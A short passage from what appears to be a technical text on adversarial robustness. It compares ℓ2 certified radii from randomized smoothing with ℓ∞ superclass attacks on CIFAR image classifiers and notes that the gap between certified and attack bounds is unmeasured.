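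These certificates use the ℓ2 norm, so they are hard to compare with the superclass attacks described earlier, most of which used an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. On a CIFAR image, the ℓ2 radius of 0.42 in the oak example covers every ℓ∞ change of up to 1.9/255. Covering 8/255 takes an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, and with $\sigma=0.5$ the trees would need more than 99.9% of the votes. No published study appears to have both certified and attacked the superclass predictions of one network under the same budget, so the gap between the certified bound and the attack bound is unknown.
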